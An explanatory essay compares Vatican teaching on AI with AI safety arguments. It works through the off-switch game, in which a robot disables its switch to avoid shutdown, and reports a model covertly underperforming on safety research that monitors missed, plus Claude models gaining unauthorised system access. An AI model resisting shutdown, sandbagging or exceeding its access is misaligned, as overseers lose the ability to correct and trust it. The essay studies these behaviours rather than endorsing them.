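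Systems with very different goals would have reason to do some of the same things. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep anyone from modifying their goals, unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom agrees with the idea but dislikes the word "drives", which suggests an inner urge. He points out that few people have a drive to file a tax return, but most adults file one because failing to would interfere with their other plans.

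Omohundro's favourite example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), on his website Self-Aware Systems, he warned that the robot would resist being turned off. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he added that it would seek more computing power, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. A robot cannot play chess while it is off, so if its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, but that members of his own audiences had stood up and screamed at Omohundro.

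Bostrom limits his claim to agents whose goals lie some way in the future. He says they would care about survival as a means to those goals "under a fairly wide range of conditions". The system must also be capable enough to recognize that shutdown threatens its goal and to act to prevent it. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something continues to pursue the goal. It would still be hard to stop, because engineers would have to find every copy.

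### A robot with an off switch

A household robot can show how a system with no inner life might come to resist correction. Russell's slogan for the problem is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) still starts from it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turned the slogan into a small mathematical model. The robot has a plan and three options. It can disable its off switch and carry out the plan, announce the plan and let its owner decide whether to press the switch, or switch itself off.

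Suppose that the robot's designers have programmed it to value delivered coffee at 10 and everything else at 0. It plans to take the fastest route, which means knocking over people in a corridor, and it estimates a 30% chance that its owner will switch it off. The expected value is 7 (70% of 10) if it leaves the off switch working and 10 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch. It does this without fear of death or hostility to its owner. She has an excellent reason to stop it, but that doesn't change its decision, because it gives no value to avoiding injuries. It would also resist being reprogrammed to make tea, because that would lower the expected value too.

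The designers could make resistance harder. If the difficulty of disabling the switch lowered the value of that option by 4, to 6, the robot would leave the switch alone. This works until a more capable robot finds an easier method.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to make the robot unsure what its owner wants. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it would do her 10 points of harm, and suppose that she can tell which. The robot now tries to maximise value for her, and its sums come out differently:

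| Option | Robot certain of its goal | Robot unsure of its owner's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and act | 10 | 2 |
| Leave the switch working and let the owner decide | 7 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The unsure robot prefers to leave the decision to her, since she will permit the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. If the owner never errs, the strength of this preference is the smaller of the robot's expected gain from a good plan (60% of 10, or 6) and its expected loss from a bad one (40% of 10, or 4). Here it is 4, the gap between 6 and 2 in the table. As the robot becomes more certain, the preference shrinks towards zero.

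The remedy depends on the owner's judgement as well as the robot's uncertainty. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. In the coffee example, if the owner judged correctly only half the time, leaving the decision to her would be worth 1 and overriding her would be worth 2. The robot would defer only if it estimated that she was right at least 60% of the time. Francis and the theologians emphasised the fear that people will let machines decide for them until their own faculties decline. That fear is connected to the researchers' fear, because a machine designed to defer to people would have less reason to do so if their judgement had declined.

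Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer one possible answer to the dicasteries' question about how to keep AI systems working for people, and other researchers are trying different ones. Conitzer, for example, considers giving a system the primary goal of being shut down, while its makers promise to shut it down if it first does a reasonable job at some task. A weak system would do the task to get shut down, and one powerful enough to escape would presumably just switch itself off. He acknowledges the idea needs more work. Both proposals change the machine's goal without requiring it to understand anything or have a conscience.

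Companies train language models on huge amounts of text and feedback rather than giving them a table of values, so real AI systems may pursue any goal less single-mindedly than the coffee robot. Developers have still reported models acting against their intentions. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without saying so, which the monitors mostly missed.

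### From "assigned" goals to "cultivated" systems

Russell can explain how systems that pursue the goals people assign to them could still slip out of control, a question the dicasteries left open in paragraph 45. He writes that the dangerous objectives will be ones "we ourselves have inserted", so no consciousness needs to emerge and invent new ones. These objectives are dangerous because people cannot state their wishes completely, which is why people in stories who get three wishes from a genie use the third to undo the first two. The coffee robot was dangerous because it did exactly what its designers told it to do.

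In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo writes that modern AI systems are "more 'cultivated' than 'built'" and that much about their inner workings remains unknown. Commonweal explains "cultivated" by comparing developers, who provide the structure on which a system grows, to a farmer, who prepares the soil but does not manufacture the fruit. The comparison is a good one because engineers choose the design and the training material, but the training process then adjusts billions of numbers that no engineer sets by hand. Engineers can test the result, but they cannot tell from the numbers everything the system will do.

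Leo's description greatly weakens the dicasteries' reassurance about goals. They had written that designers and programmers establish the processes that govern AI systems. If developers grow a system and do not fully know how it works, they cannot be sure that it pursues the goal they intended, or that it would in a situation they never tested. Leo does not say that such a system might resist correction, but he has accepted two premises of the safety argument, that developers do not design these systems' behaviour in detail and that they cannot fully inspect it afterwards.

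### The dispute over "tool"

Elsewhere the Vatican describes AI as a tool, which fits poorly with paragraph 98. The dicasteries call generative AI "a tool, not a person", and write that, "like any tool", AI is an extension of human power. They want people to use it "only as a tool to complement human intelligence". Francis also compared AI to a flint knife, though he qualified the comparison. Leo returned to the difference between tools and persons in October 2026.

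Critics can object that calling AI a tool hides what is new about it. A hammer stays where its owner leaves it, does not form plans and cannot gain anything by hiding. People who think of AI as a hammer will look for a wicked or careless user when something goes wrong, and may overlook a system that causes harm even when everyone uses it as instructed. The choice between tool and person also leaves out agents. Russell explains that in AI research an agent is anything that perceives and acts, even a thermostat, so a system can be an agent without being a person or a moral agent.

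The Vatican's dicasteries have a good reply, which is that responsibility should stay with people. Saying that an AI system "decided" something makes it easier for the company that sold it to avoid responsibility. The dicasteries quote the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who wrote that "it is unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine", and they ask for someone to be accountable at each stage of any decision that involves AI. Commonweal reads Leo's farming image the same way, insisting that cultivating a system does not reduce its developers' responsibility.

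This reply justifies refusing to call AI a person, but it does not require calling AI a tool. The Bible itself offers an example of a third category, something that acts on its own but is not a person. In the Book of Exodus, if an ox has a habit of goring and kills someone after its owner has ignored warnings to keep it in, the owner is to be put to death for failing to restrain it. The Vatican could speak of AI in this way without changing its account of human intelligence. It would then be easier to see that a company could be fully responsible for what a system did after release and still be unable to stop it.

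## Does calling AGI an idol mean dismissing its dangers?

Near its end, *Antiqua et Nova* turns from hopes for AGI to idolatry, which means giving something made by humans the trust or worship owed to God. It cites the story in Exodus of the golden calf, which the Israelites made from their earrings and worshipped while Moses was away on Mount Sinai. The calf itself could not hurt anyone, so a reader might conclude that the Vatican thinks AGI is harmless too.

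### An idol that answers back

In paragraph 104, the dicasteries observe that people are ceding more and more control of the world's resources to machines. Some scientists and futurists hope that AGI will bring "unimaginable advancements", and some people, as society drifts away from religion, look to AI for meaning or fulfilment. A footnote refers to the opening of Augustine's *Confessions*, where he tells God that the human heart is restless until it rests in him. On this view, the longing is healthy but misdirected, and even an AGI that cured every disease would not satisfy it.

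The dicasteries think AI may tempt people more than older idols did because it can speak, "or at least gives the illusion of doing so", whereas the statues mocked in Psalm 115 have mouths but cannot speak. They also refer to a verse in the Book of Revelation in which the image of a beast receives breath and speaks. They cite the verse for the speech, but in it the image also has everyone who refuses to worship it killed.

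*Antiqua et Nova* argues that people who worship AI are worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work". AI is "but a pale reflection of humanity", because human minds design it, human material trains it and human labour keeps it running. A footnote quotes John Paul II, who wrote in 1987 that unless people guide their growing resources by a moral understanding, those resources easily turn "against man to oppress him". The charge of idolatry therefore includes a warning about danger, though the danger is slavery rather than extinction.

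### The technocratic paradigm

Francis's account of how people might come to worship a machine begins with the technocratic paradigm, his name for letting efficiency, control and profit decide everything. The International Theological Commission summarises it as a way of seeing the world as a formless reality "entirely available for manipulation". Francis thought that people once used technology mostly to work with the possibilities things offered, but now try to extract everything they can, which makes it easy to believe in unlimited growth.

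Someone who looks at the world this way sees a forest as timber and may see the ageing and death of the human body as engineering faults. In the end people turn to technology to learn what life is for. The Commission writes that they then no longer show the Creator's glory but "take His place".

Francis's description of people also fits the kind of machine that alignment researchers fear. Bostrom's imaginary system whose only goal is to count grains of sand would treat forests, and the people in them, as material for its project. The paradigm also helps explain why anyone might build such a system, since a company that values only speed and profit has little reason to stop and check what it has made.

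A Catholic could turn the same critique against safety research, because alignment research looks for technical remedies and also aims at control. In *Laudato si’*, Francis warned that people who seek only a technical remedy for each environmental problem hide the deeper ones. He objected to stopping at the technical remedy. Engineers who keep a reactor from melting down also apply one, and they do not have to believe that engineering will save the world.

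### Babel, Jerusalem and the "more than human"

Leo puts the technocratic paradigm first in the third chapter of *Magnifica humanitas*, which is about technology and dominance. Earlier in the encyclical, in paragraphs 7 to 10, he sets out the choice by contrasting two biblical building projects. At Babel, people who share one language build a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, until God confuses their speech and scatters them. Nehemiah, an official at the Persian court, goes home to a ruined Jerusalem and organises the repair of its walls, with many families working on the stretch nearest their own houses.

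The stories of Babel and Nehemiah are both about building, so Leo's contrast between them is not an argument against technology. Nor does it support the idea that proud projects always fail by themselves. In Genesis, God intervenes at Babel because, he says, nothing the builders plan will now be impossible for them. Nehemiah's labourers expect an attack, so they work with one hand and hold a weapon in the other. A Christian who thinks AI companies are rebuilding Babel therefore has no biblical reason to assume that AI's power will stay limited, and one who prefers Nehemiah's project has good reason to take precautions.

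In paragraphs 115 to 117, Leo treats transhumanism and posthumanism as a background ideology that influences technology even where nobody professes it. The Commission calls the transhumanist quest for immortality in this world "both naive and arrogant". Posthumanists, in the Commission's strict sense of the word, deny that there is a human form worth preserving and blur the line between people and machines. The Commission thinks they are trying to escape a humanity they no longer value.

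Leo's encyclical never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to The Verge Today's *Pope ai encyclical tech industry reactions* (2026). The explicit link between AGI and idolatry therefore comes from the dicasteries' note, which has less authority than the encyclical.

In paragraphs 126 to 128, Leo teaches that the true way to become "more than human" is through grace, God's free gift of a share in his own life. He does not tell people to stop wanting to be more than they are. The Commission traces the idea to Dante, who coined the verb *transumanar* in the *Paradiso* for passing beyond the human, and quotes Francis's sentence "We become fully human when we become more than human". It calls deification by grace the "exact opposite of transhumanist self-deification".

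Christians hope for grace, which they receive as a gift, whereas transhumanists expect to improve human beings by their own efforts. The Commission fears that enhancement would create a superior class, but God offers grace to everyone. Christians also expect the resurrection of the body, while transhumanists tend to regard the body as defective.

The Vatican has since carried this idea into ordinary church life. In November 2026 it announced that the theme of Leo's message for Lent 2027 would be "Let us embrace fragility". Stanton (2026) reported in *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* that the Vatican contrasted this theme with the false hope of a humanity that "wants to recreate itself without limits". A person could follow this advice about what to hope for without having any opinion about what machines will be able to do in five years.

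### Do technologists really talk about salvation?

The Commission describes a market of digital religions where people ask for virtual blessings and even exorcisms. It warns that a "virtual God" could replace the living God and claim to "save" humanity through technical performance. Coda Story, a news site, goes further, describing AI as a rival faith with prophets and "promises of salvation".

A few technologists have talked this way. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, registered a church called Way of the Future and told *Wired* in 2017 that the coming machine "will effectively be a god". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines, asked in the documentary *Transcendent Man* whether God exists and answered, "not yet".

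Other remarks are more ambiguous. In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, Newport retells a story about a technology leader who was not a Catholic but went to an early Mass during a conference. When another guest asked him why, he said, "We’re building something that is going to change life as we know it", and that he wanted to keep in touch with what humans have always cared about. Newport found the exchange chilling. The man's ambition was enormous, but he went to church to look for values, so he was not expecting to get them from his machine.

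Catholic writers disagree about how common the religious attitude is. *Almost a Blasphemy* (2026), Catholic Outlook's reprint of a Commonweal essay, follows Adam Becker, who argues in *More Everything Forever* that many influential people in technology sincerely believe in a future of godlike machines and digital immortality. Camosy (2026), in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, grants that transhumanism has some support in Silicon Valley but thinks many people at the AI companies share the Church's view of humanity. Both could be right, since a few believers can have a lot of influence if they run the companies.

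Whether developers idolize AGI matters for the charge of idolatry but much less for the danger, since devout Catholics could still train a system that resists correction.

### Harmless idols and powerful ones

In the Bible, the prophet Jeremiah compares idols to scarecrows in a cucumber field and tells his readers not to fear them, because they can do neither harm nor good. The idolaters he describes mistakenly believe that a piece of carved wood has the power to help them. If AGI were an idol of this kind, people who expect it to save the world and people who expect it to end the world would be making the same mistake.

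Christians also use the word "idol" for things that have real power. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* lists money and the state among the things people idolise. Christians who accused the Nazis of idolising the state meant that people were giving it trust and obedience it did not deserve. They did not think the German army was harmless.

The dicasteries make a similar point when they write that AI "must never be ascribed undue worth". They quote the Book of Wisdom, which teaches that the maker of an idol is better than the idol because he is alive and it is dead. This ranks the two by dignity, and a lifeless thing, such as a landslide, can still be dangerous.

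The charge of idolatry is therefore compatible with opposite forecasts. One Catholic may think that companies have wildly oversold their products and that AGI will never exist, while another may expect AGI within five years and think it could kill everyone. Both can accept everything in paragraphs 104 to 107, because people can make an idol of something imaginary or of something dangerous.

In the passage, the dicasteries write that AI is "sustained through human labor". If so, a hostile system would still need people to run its power stations and make its chips, and killing them would be self-defeating. This is a serious argument against some stories of sudden extinction, but it depends on how much of that work machines can do, which may change. A system that needs human workers could also do immense harm while keeping enough of them alive.

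Idolatry may make the danger worse. The dicasteries worry about people who treat AI as an "Other" greater than themselves, "with which to share existence and responsibilities". People who trust a machine that much will stop checking its answers and hand it decisions they cannot easily take back. Psalm 115 adds that those who make idols become like them, which is close to the Commission's fear that people will let their own faculties decline.

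If a report by the news site Axios is right, the temptation to share responsibilities with AI has reached the companies that build it. Stanton writes that, according to Axios, some people inside Anthropic think sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions that humans now make. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, denied holding this view and wrote that people should never "surrender" their free will to AI.

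Leo's remark in paragraph 116 also fits both forecasts. He teaches that transhumanist and posthumanist ideas, though largely speculative, still shape real choices. Sceptics can stress that the ideas are speculative, while people who fear AGI can stress their influence. Investors who believe in superintelligence will pay for attempts to build it, and a failed attempt might still produce something dangerous. In 1669 the alchemist Hennig Brand boiled down urine while looking for a substance that would make gold. He discovered phosphorus instead, which armies later put into incendiary bombs.

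### The dispute over AGI as a myth

No Vatican official seems to have explicitly called AGI, or the fear that it could cause human extinction, a myth. The International Theological Commission comes closest in paragraph 51, where it introduces its discussion of science fiction, which includes the fear of machine takeover, as a study of "the myths developed by mass culture". But it seems to use "myths" to mean stories in which a culture explores its hopes and fears, since it finds such films and novels useful.

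The Commission is more dismissive in paragraph 63, where it allows that transhumanist and posthumanist dreams may seem "a remote possibility", or an exaggeration. Those dreams are about people transforming themselves, not machines escaping control. Catholic journalists have also called them a "myth", as Esparza (2026) does with the dream of a superhuman future in *Vatican warns against “tech superhuman” myth*. A person can reject that dream and still fear that machines will escape control.

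The essayist in Catholic Outlook makes the stronger claim that the obsolescence of humanity is "an intellectual error to be avoided", not a real prospect to welcome or fear. On this reading of the Commission's study, the only danger is that people might come to believe that machines can or ought to replace them. This is sound Catholic doctrine if it means that no machine could ever be worth more than a person. It does not follow that no machine could defeat or kill people, and the Commission itself wrote that AGI could have consequences beyond human control. The essayist is also less confident at the end, writing that the Church may have to defend humanity even if the scenarios the theologians fear "should turn out to be inevitable".

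The plainest dismissal comes from outside the Church. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the worry that AGI will go rogue "science fiction" and argues that policymakers who obsess over it are ignoring slower harms that have already begun. The title credits the Vatican with seeing further than Washington, but "science fiction" is CSIS's phrase. The Vatican's dicasteries had written that the danger to human survival from AI weapons "demands serious attention".

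Both sceptics of existential risk from AI and campaigners against it could quote Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Francis on AI. In *The Pope’s AI guru on the human impact of tech*, the consulting firm Roland Berger asked him about the biggest and potentially existential risks of AI. He answered that anyone who can "hack language" can hack culture and knowledge, and did not discuss extinction. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he describes systems designed to surpass "the faculties that define our species" and opposes building them without proven safety and public consent. The two positions are consistent, because a person can worry about both manipulation and superintelligence.

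Cardinal Parolin also treats the stakes as real. In September 2026, as researchers' warnings multiplied, he called for international cooperation on AI and said that "the future of humanity" was at stake, according to The Catholic Herald. The phrase could refer to the quality of human life as well as its survival.

The Vatican may simply be cautious about vocabulary. According to Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, the concept of superintelligence is contested, and the Vatican does not want to speak too soon and be contradicted by later developments. That would explain why Leo avoids the word, but it is no reason to think superintelligence is impossible. Some Catholics avoid the difficulty by starting from other risks. In an episode of the podcast Catholic Futurist, the bioethicist Father Michael Baggot and a guest from the Future of Life Institute discuss why the most dangerous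 risks of AI "require no leap of speculative logic".

Even so, the charge of idolatry can draw attention away from the danger. Inside the Vatican's *Vatican on AI* (2025), a letter from an independent Catholic magazine, says the note essentially teaches that the search for AI could become idolatry. Nicholas Sawicki, writing for a lay Catholic association, calls the temptation to look to AI for meaning perhaps the note's "most urgent warning" and does not mention extinction. Neither writer denies that AI could threaten human survival, but people who read only their summaries would be unlikely to realize that the dicasteries had raised the possibility.

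### Fear as a form of worship

People who fear AGI can reply that the charge of idolatry doesn't fit them. They don't expect AGI to save them, and many of them, unlike the Israelites who made the golden calf, don't want it built at all.

The Bible sometimes links fear with worship. In the Second Book of Kings, God forbids the Israelites to "fear other gods" or bow down to them. A person can likewise attribute godlike power to a machine by dreading it. The Catholic Outlook essay mentions people who tremble before an almost omnipotent "basilisk", a future AI that would resurrect and forever punish those who had not worked hard enough to bring it about. The idea comes from a 2010 internet forum post, and few safety researchers take it seriously. Levandowski is a better example, because he both feared AI and founded a church for it. He expected it to take charge of the planet, asked his interviewer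 whether people would rather be its pets or its livestock, and thought it wise to be on good terms with it beforehand.

Some serious warnings also come close to describing AI as omnipotent. In a passage Stanton quotes, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". If that were literally true, no precaution could work. But Coxon was urging people not to underestimate the technology, and such a warning makes sense only if they can still act on it.

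What people do about their fear of AI is a better guide to whether they treat it as an idol than how frightened they sound. Worshippers try to please a god, whereas engineers who fear a reactor inspect it more carefully. By this standard, someone who designs off switches or campaigns for a treaty is not an idolater. The charge applies more plausibly to people who think superintelligence might kill everyone but help to build it anyway, because they believe someone else will if they don't and would rather do it themselves. They may be right that a careful company is better than a careless one. But they are serving something they fear because they think its arrival is inevitable, and Leo rejects that premise. In an October 2026 speech quoted in Marcus's *Report from the Vatican* (2026), he told an audience that included AI researchers that the future of AI "is not pre-determined" and that people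 have a responsibility to reject its applications when necessary.

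## How does Pope Leo's encyclical weigh present harms against catastrophe?

In *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo asks for a slower pace of AI development, human control over lethal decisions and an end to the race for dominance. People who fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction ask for much the same things. But Leo never mentions superintelligence, and he spends most of the encyclical on harms that people already suffer or can easily foresee.

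### The launch

Popes usually leave others to present their encyclicals, but Leo came in person to the Vatican's Synod Hall on 25 May 2026, ten days after signing the text. Diplomats, journalists and senior Vatican officials filled the hall, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026). Cardinal Fernández presented the letter with Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads that dicastery. Czerny played a key part in creating *Laudato si’* and seems to have done the same for this encyclical, according to America Magazine's *Pope Leo will publish first encyclical ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ on preserving humanity* (2026). His involvement may help explain why Leo, like Francis, writes about technology mainly as a matter of power and justice.

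The speakers had different dangers in mind. Fernández warned against enthusiasts who think humanity will become "marvellous" by escaping pain, since escaping it entirely might also extinguish love. Anna Rowlands, a theologian at Durham University, insisted that the letter was "not neutral" and described it as a critique of mechanistic utilitarianism (The Catholic Herald, 2026). An expert in Catholic social teaching, she had spent several years helping with the Church's worldwide listening exercise, but she calls the invitation to help with the launch a surprise in *The story of Pope Leo's landmark text on AI technology* (Rowlands, 2026).

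In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), the pope listed what people had told him while he prepared the encyclical. Scientists and engineers had described technologies that could relieve immense suffering, and parents and teachers had said they were worried about the young. He had heard "very troubling" accounts of algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people healthcare or work. He had also heard of increasingly autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively".

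The remark about weapons is the closest he came to describing loss of control. He attributed it to others, though he clearly took it seriously, and he applied it only to war. He spoke of "the gravity of the moment" and the future of humanity, but did not mention superintelligence or extinction. He also told his audience that the Church has no technical answers. That is a good reason for a pope not to predict what machines will do, but he could still have reported what the people who build them fear.

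One of those people, Christopher Olah, was sitting with him. Olah is a co-founder of Anthropic and leads a team there that studies what happens inside AI models. According to Fortune (2026), he left OpenAI in 2020 with a group of colleagues who were worried about AI safety. They founded Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion by early June 2026, after a recent funding round.

In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah began by admitting that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named the need to make money and stay at the frontier of research, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. He asked for critics outside those incentives who would "insist on safety" and tell the companies when they were failing.

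He then named three questions he thought the world most needed to hear from the Church about. The first was how to support people whose work AI replaces and share AI's gains with poor countries. The second was what it would mean for people and families to flourish among such machines. The third was what the models are, since his team keeps finding things inside them that are "mysterious, even unsettling", including states that function like joy, fear and grief.

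Olah, who had changed jobs over AI safety, used his few minutes with the pope and the world's press to talk about labour, flourishing and the inner life of machines. He did not say that AI might kill everyone or that people might lose control of it. He was a guest, and he may have chosen subjects on which he thought theologians could help. But neither he nor Leo mentioned that morning that some of the engineers building AI think it could end the human race.

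### What Leo mentions and what he leaves out

The encyclical runs to roughly 42,000 words, according to Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026). Leo writes mostly about truth, work, people's dependence on machines, inequality, concentrated power and war. The passages that bear most directly on catastrophe are paragraphs 14, 104 to 107, 110 and 197 to 200. These are ten of more than two hundred paragraphs, and even in them Leo is often writing about something else.

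| Subject | Treatment in *Magnifica humanitas* |
|---|---|
| AGI | No mention |
| Superintelligence | No mention |
| Extinction caused by a misaligned AI system | No discussion |
| How little developers know about their systems' inner workings | Paragraph 98 |
| Accountability for how AI is designed | Paragraphs 104–105 |
| The pace of development | Paragraph 106 |
| Alignment | Paragraph 107, as a question of whose values |
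| Races for dominance | Paragraph 110 |
| Nuclear arms | Paragraph 194 |
| Lethal and irreversible decisions | Paragraphs 197–200 |

Leo's silence about AGI surprised even Levin, a sympathetic reader. Levin's summary and commentary, *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, notes that Leo concentrates on today's technology. It suggests treating the encyclical as the start of a conversation, since future systems will raise more urgent moral questions. Häggström is harsher in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*. He finds Leo's treatment of work superficial, but considers the absence of any discussion of existential risk from a misaligned superintelligence a worse flaw.

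Leo probably chose to leave these subjects out, since the Vatican already knew about them. Fernández had signed *Antiqua et Nova*, which uses the terms "AGI" and "existential risk", and had authorised the theologians' study that discusses AGI escaping human control. America Magazine notes that his department always has an important say in the writing of encyclicals. Leo gave no reason for the omission in the encyclical or at the launch.

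When Leo discusses control in the encyclical, he mostly asks which people have it. He is troubled that a few companies and governments control systems on which everyone else depends. He rarely treats AI as an agent that might pursue its own aims. The difference affects which remedies would work, because a government can break up a company that has too much control, but doing so does nothing about a system that no company controls.

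### Unfounded fear and founded fear

In paragraph 14, near the start, Leo warns against both naïve enthusiasm about AI and unfounded fear of it. The adjectives limit what he rejects, since either enthusiasm or fear can be based on evidence. His warning therefore does not necessarily dismiss people who predict doom.

This is an improvement on Francis's blanket advice to "set aside catastrophic predictions", because Leo leaves room for predictions that are well supported. But he does not explain how to recognise one, and nearly everyone in the dispute about AI thinks the other side's fears or hopes are baseless. Leo asks readers for a balanced attitude, but the right amount of fear depends on whether the probability of disaster is one in ten or one in a million, which his paragraph cannot settle.

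At the launch Leo dropped the qualification and said, "Let’s not fear artificial intelligence". In the same passage he said people cannot be careless with their "most powerful technical instruments" and quoted Saint Paul's advice to stay awake. He seems to object, as Francis did, to fear that paralyses people, and to want vigilance instead.

### Accountability and pace

Leo does not regard technology as neutral. In Levin's summary, he thinks it reflects the people who design, fund, regulate and use it. If a hospital buys software that ranks patients by the cost of their treatment, someone has made a moral decision before any doctor opens the program. Leo therefore turns to design and accountability in paragraphs 104 and 105. People have to answer for what they build into a system as well as for how they use it.

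Accountability for design fits the safety researchers' concerns better than the older Vatican emphasis on good and bad use. But it works best for harms that people survive and can seek a remedy for. If an algorithm wrongly refuses people loans, they can sue, journalists can investigate, and the bank can correct the program. Nobody would be left to hold a company to account after human extinction, so for that kind of harm, accountability would have to take the form of tests that a company must pass before it trains or releases a system.

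Leo accepts in paragraph 98 that developers do not fully know how their systems work inside, so he cannot expect them to explain every outcome afterwards. They can still answer for releasing a system they did not fully understand.

In paragraph 106, Pope Leo asks for a slower pace. Legislatures, courts, schools and families take longer to adapt than companies take to release a new model, so speed transfers decisions from the public to the companies. That argument holds even if AI is perfectly safe. Alignment researchers have another reason to want more time: they might find out how to make a very capable system safe before someone builds one.

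A slowdown helps only if the leading developers slow down together. Suppose two companies would each like to test a new model for six more months, but each expects the other to release immediately. Both will then release early. Olah more or less described this when he spoke of the pressure to stay at the research frontier. Urging one conscientious company to wait might let a less careful one take the lead, so paragraph 106 depends on what Leo says about races in paragraph 110.

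### The argument about alignment

Paragraph 107 is the closest Leo comes to the technical debate. There he argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough if only a few people choose the values. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever trains an AI system has to settle what it will refuse, what it will recommend and how it will talk about good and evil.
2. A small number of companies train the systems that very large numbers of people use.
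3. Those people had no part in the decisions and mostly cannot see them.
4. The companies' morality therefore becomes an invisible infrastructure, which everyone relies on and hardly anyone notices.
5. So even a system that behaves exactly as its makers intended may wrong the people who use it.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should give up her job to look after her father, who has dementia. The company has trained the chatbot to put the user's wellbeing first, so it gently encourages her to find a nursing home. A priest or a sister might have given the same advice, but the woman would have known who was speaking and what they believed, and she could have asked someone else. When the same chatbot advises a million other families, one company's view of what children owe their parents starts to look like common sense.

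Olah accepts much of this. He said in the Synod Hall that "what character we choose" for a model is a question for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large. However, the company still makes that choice, and any bishops it consults have no vote.

An obvious objection to Leo is that somebody has to choose a system's values, because a system with none would help a poisoner as readily as a nurse. Governments could decide instead of companies, but a state that wrote its morality into every machine could be far more oppressive than a firm that customers can leave. Publishing the rules would make the infrastructure visible but would not change who wrote them. Catholic social doctrine offers the principle of subsidiarity, under which larger bodies should not take over decisions that smaller ones can make well. Families, schools and religious communities could then set many of a system's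 values for themselves, within limits that protect everyone else. No one has yet worked out in detail how to draw those limits for AI, and the limits would also express somebody's morality.

The safety researcher worries that training might produce a system that behaves well in every test and pursues something else once it is powerful enough to get away with it. The two worries fit together like this:

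| | The engineers succeed | The engineers fail |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people choose the values** | The few impose their morality on everyone | The system pursues aims that nobody chose |
| **The wider public chooses the values** | The outcome Leo hopes for | The system pursues aims that nobody chose |

If engineers fail to make an AI system really absorb the values chosen for it, it makes no difference who chose them. A system that had not absorbed an admirable charter agreed by a worldwide assembly would be just as dangerous as one that had not absorbed the wishes of a single billionaire.

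If alignment researchers succeed, Leo's worry becomes more serious, because a tyrant would no longer have to fear that his machines might disobey. Researchers who ask only whether a superintelligent system will do what its makers want overlook what happens to everyone else if it does. Some researchers do worry about this, but it is easy to speak of "human values" as if people agreed about them, and Leo is right to object to that.

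He leaves out the whole right-hand column of the table. He fears that the companies' morality will become everyone's infrastructure, so he has to assume that the companies can build their morality into their models. That assumption fits badly with paragraph 98, because developers who do not fully understand a system may not know whose morality, if anyone's, it has absorbed. At the launch, Olah said that the models remain "in important ways mysterious even to those of us who train them".

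On 30 July, two months after Olah's speech, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents were not catastrophes, but they happened at a company whose founders had left their previous employer over safety. Giving the public a say in Claude's values would not have been enough to prevent them.

### Disarming AI

In paragraph 110, Leo uses "disarming AI" to mean freeing it from military, commercial and geopolitical races for dominance. At the launch he admitted that the word was strong and said he had chosen it to attract attention and awaken consciences. He wants AI freed from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". Just Tech's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* takes him to mean that people should discard the mentality of domination in their quest for geopolitical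 or commercial power.

This is broader than ordinary disarmament, and also vaguer. An inspector can count the weapons a government hands over or destroys, but can't measure a change of mentality in the same way. A company could announce that it had given up domination and continue to train the same models on the same schedule. Leo compares AI with nuclear energy, which must also serve everyone, but he does not say what an AI company would have to dismantle.

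The idea is still relevant to catastrophe, because races are a major reason a company might release a system it knows is unsafe. Competitors cut testing short and hide problems from one another. Governments that see AI as a source of military advantage have a motive to resist limits on it, and may stop a firm that wants to disarm even partly. When the Vatican announced its launch programme, Anthropic was suing the US administration in a dispute over military use of its technology. The company said the government had illegally retaliated against it for trying to set limits, America Magazine reported.

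Using paragraph 110 to argue for preventing extinction is complicated, because Leo objects to concentrated power as well as to racing, and the remedy for one can worsen the other. If regulators broke up the leading companies, power would be less concentrated, but more companies would be racing. If governments merged all advanced research into one project, the race might end, but whoever ran the project would have more power than any company has now. Leo would presumably answer that a single project must be accountable to everyone, which is reasonable but much harder to achieve than a breakup or a merger.

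### Lethal and irreversible decisions

Leo discusses war much later in the encyclical. After addressing nuclear arms in paragraph 194, he insists in paragraphs 197 to 200 that humans must keep lethal and irreversible decisions for themselves. Francis had already said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The word "irreversible" extends this principle to decisions that kill nobody at the time but cannot be undone.

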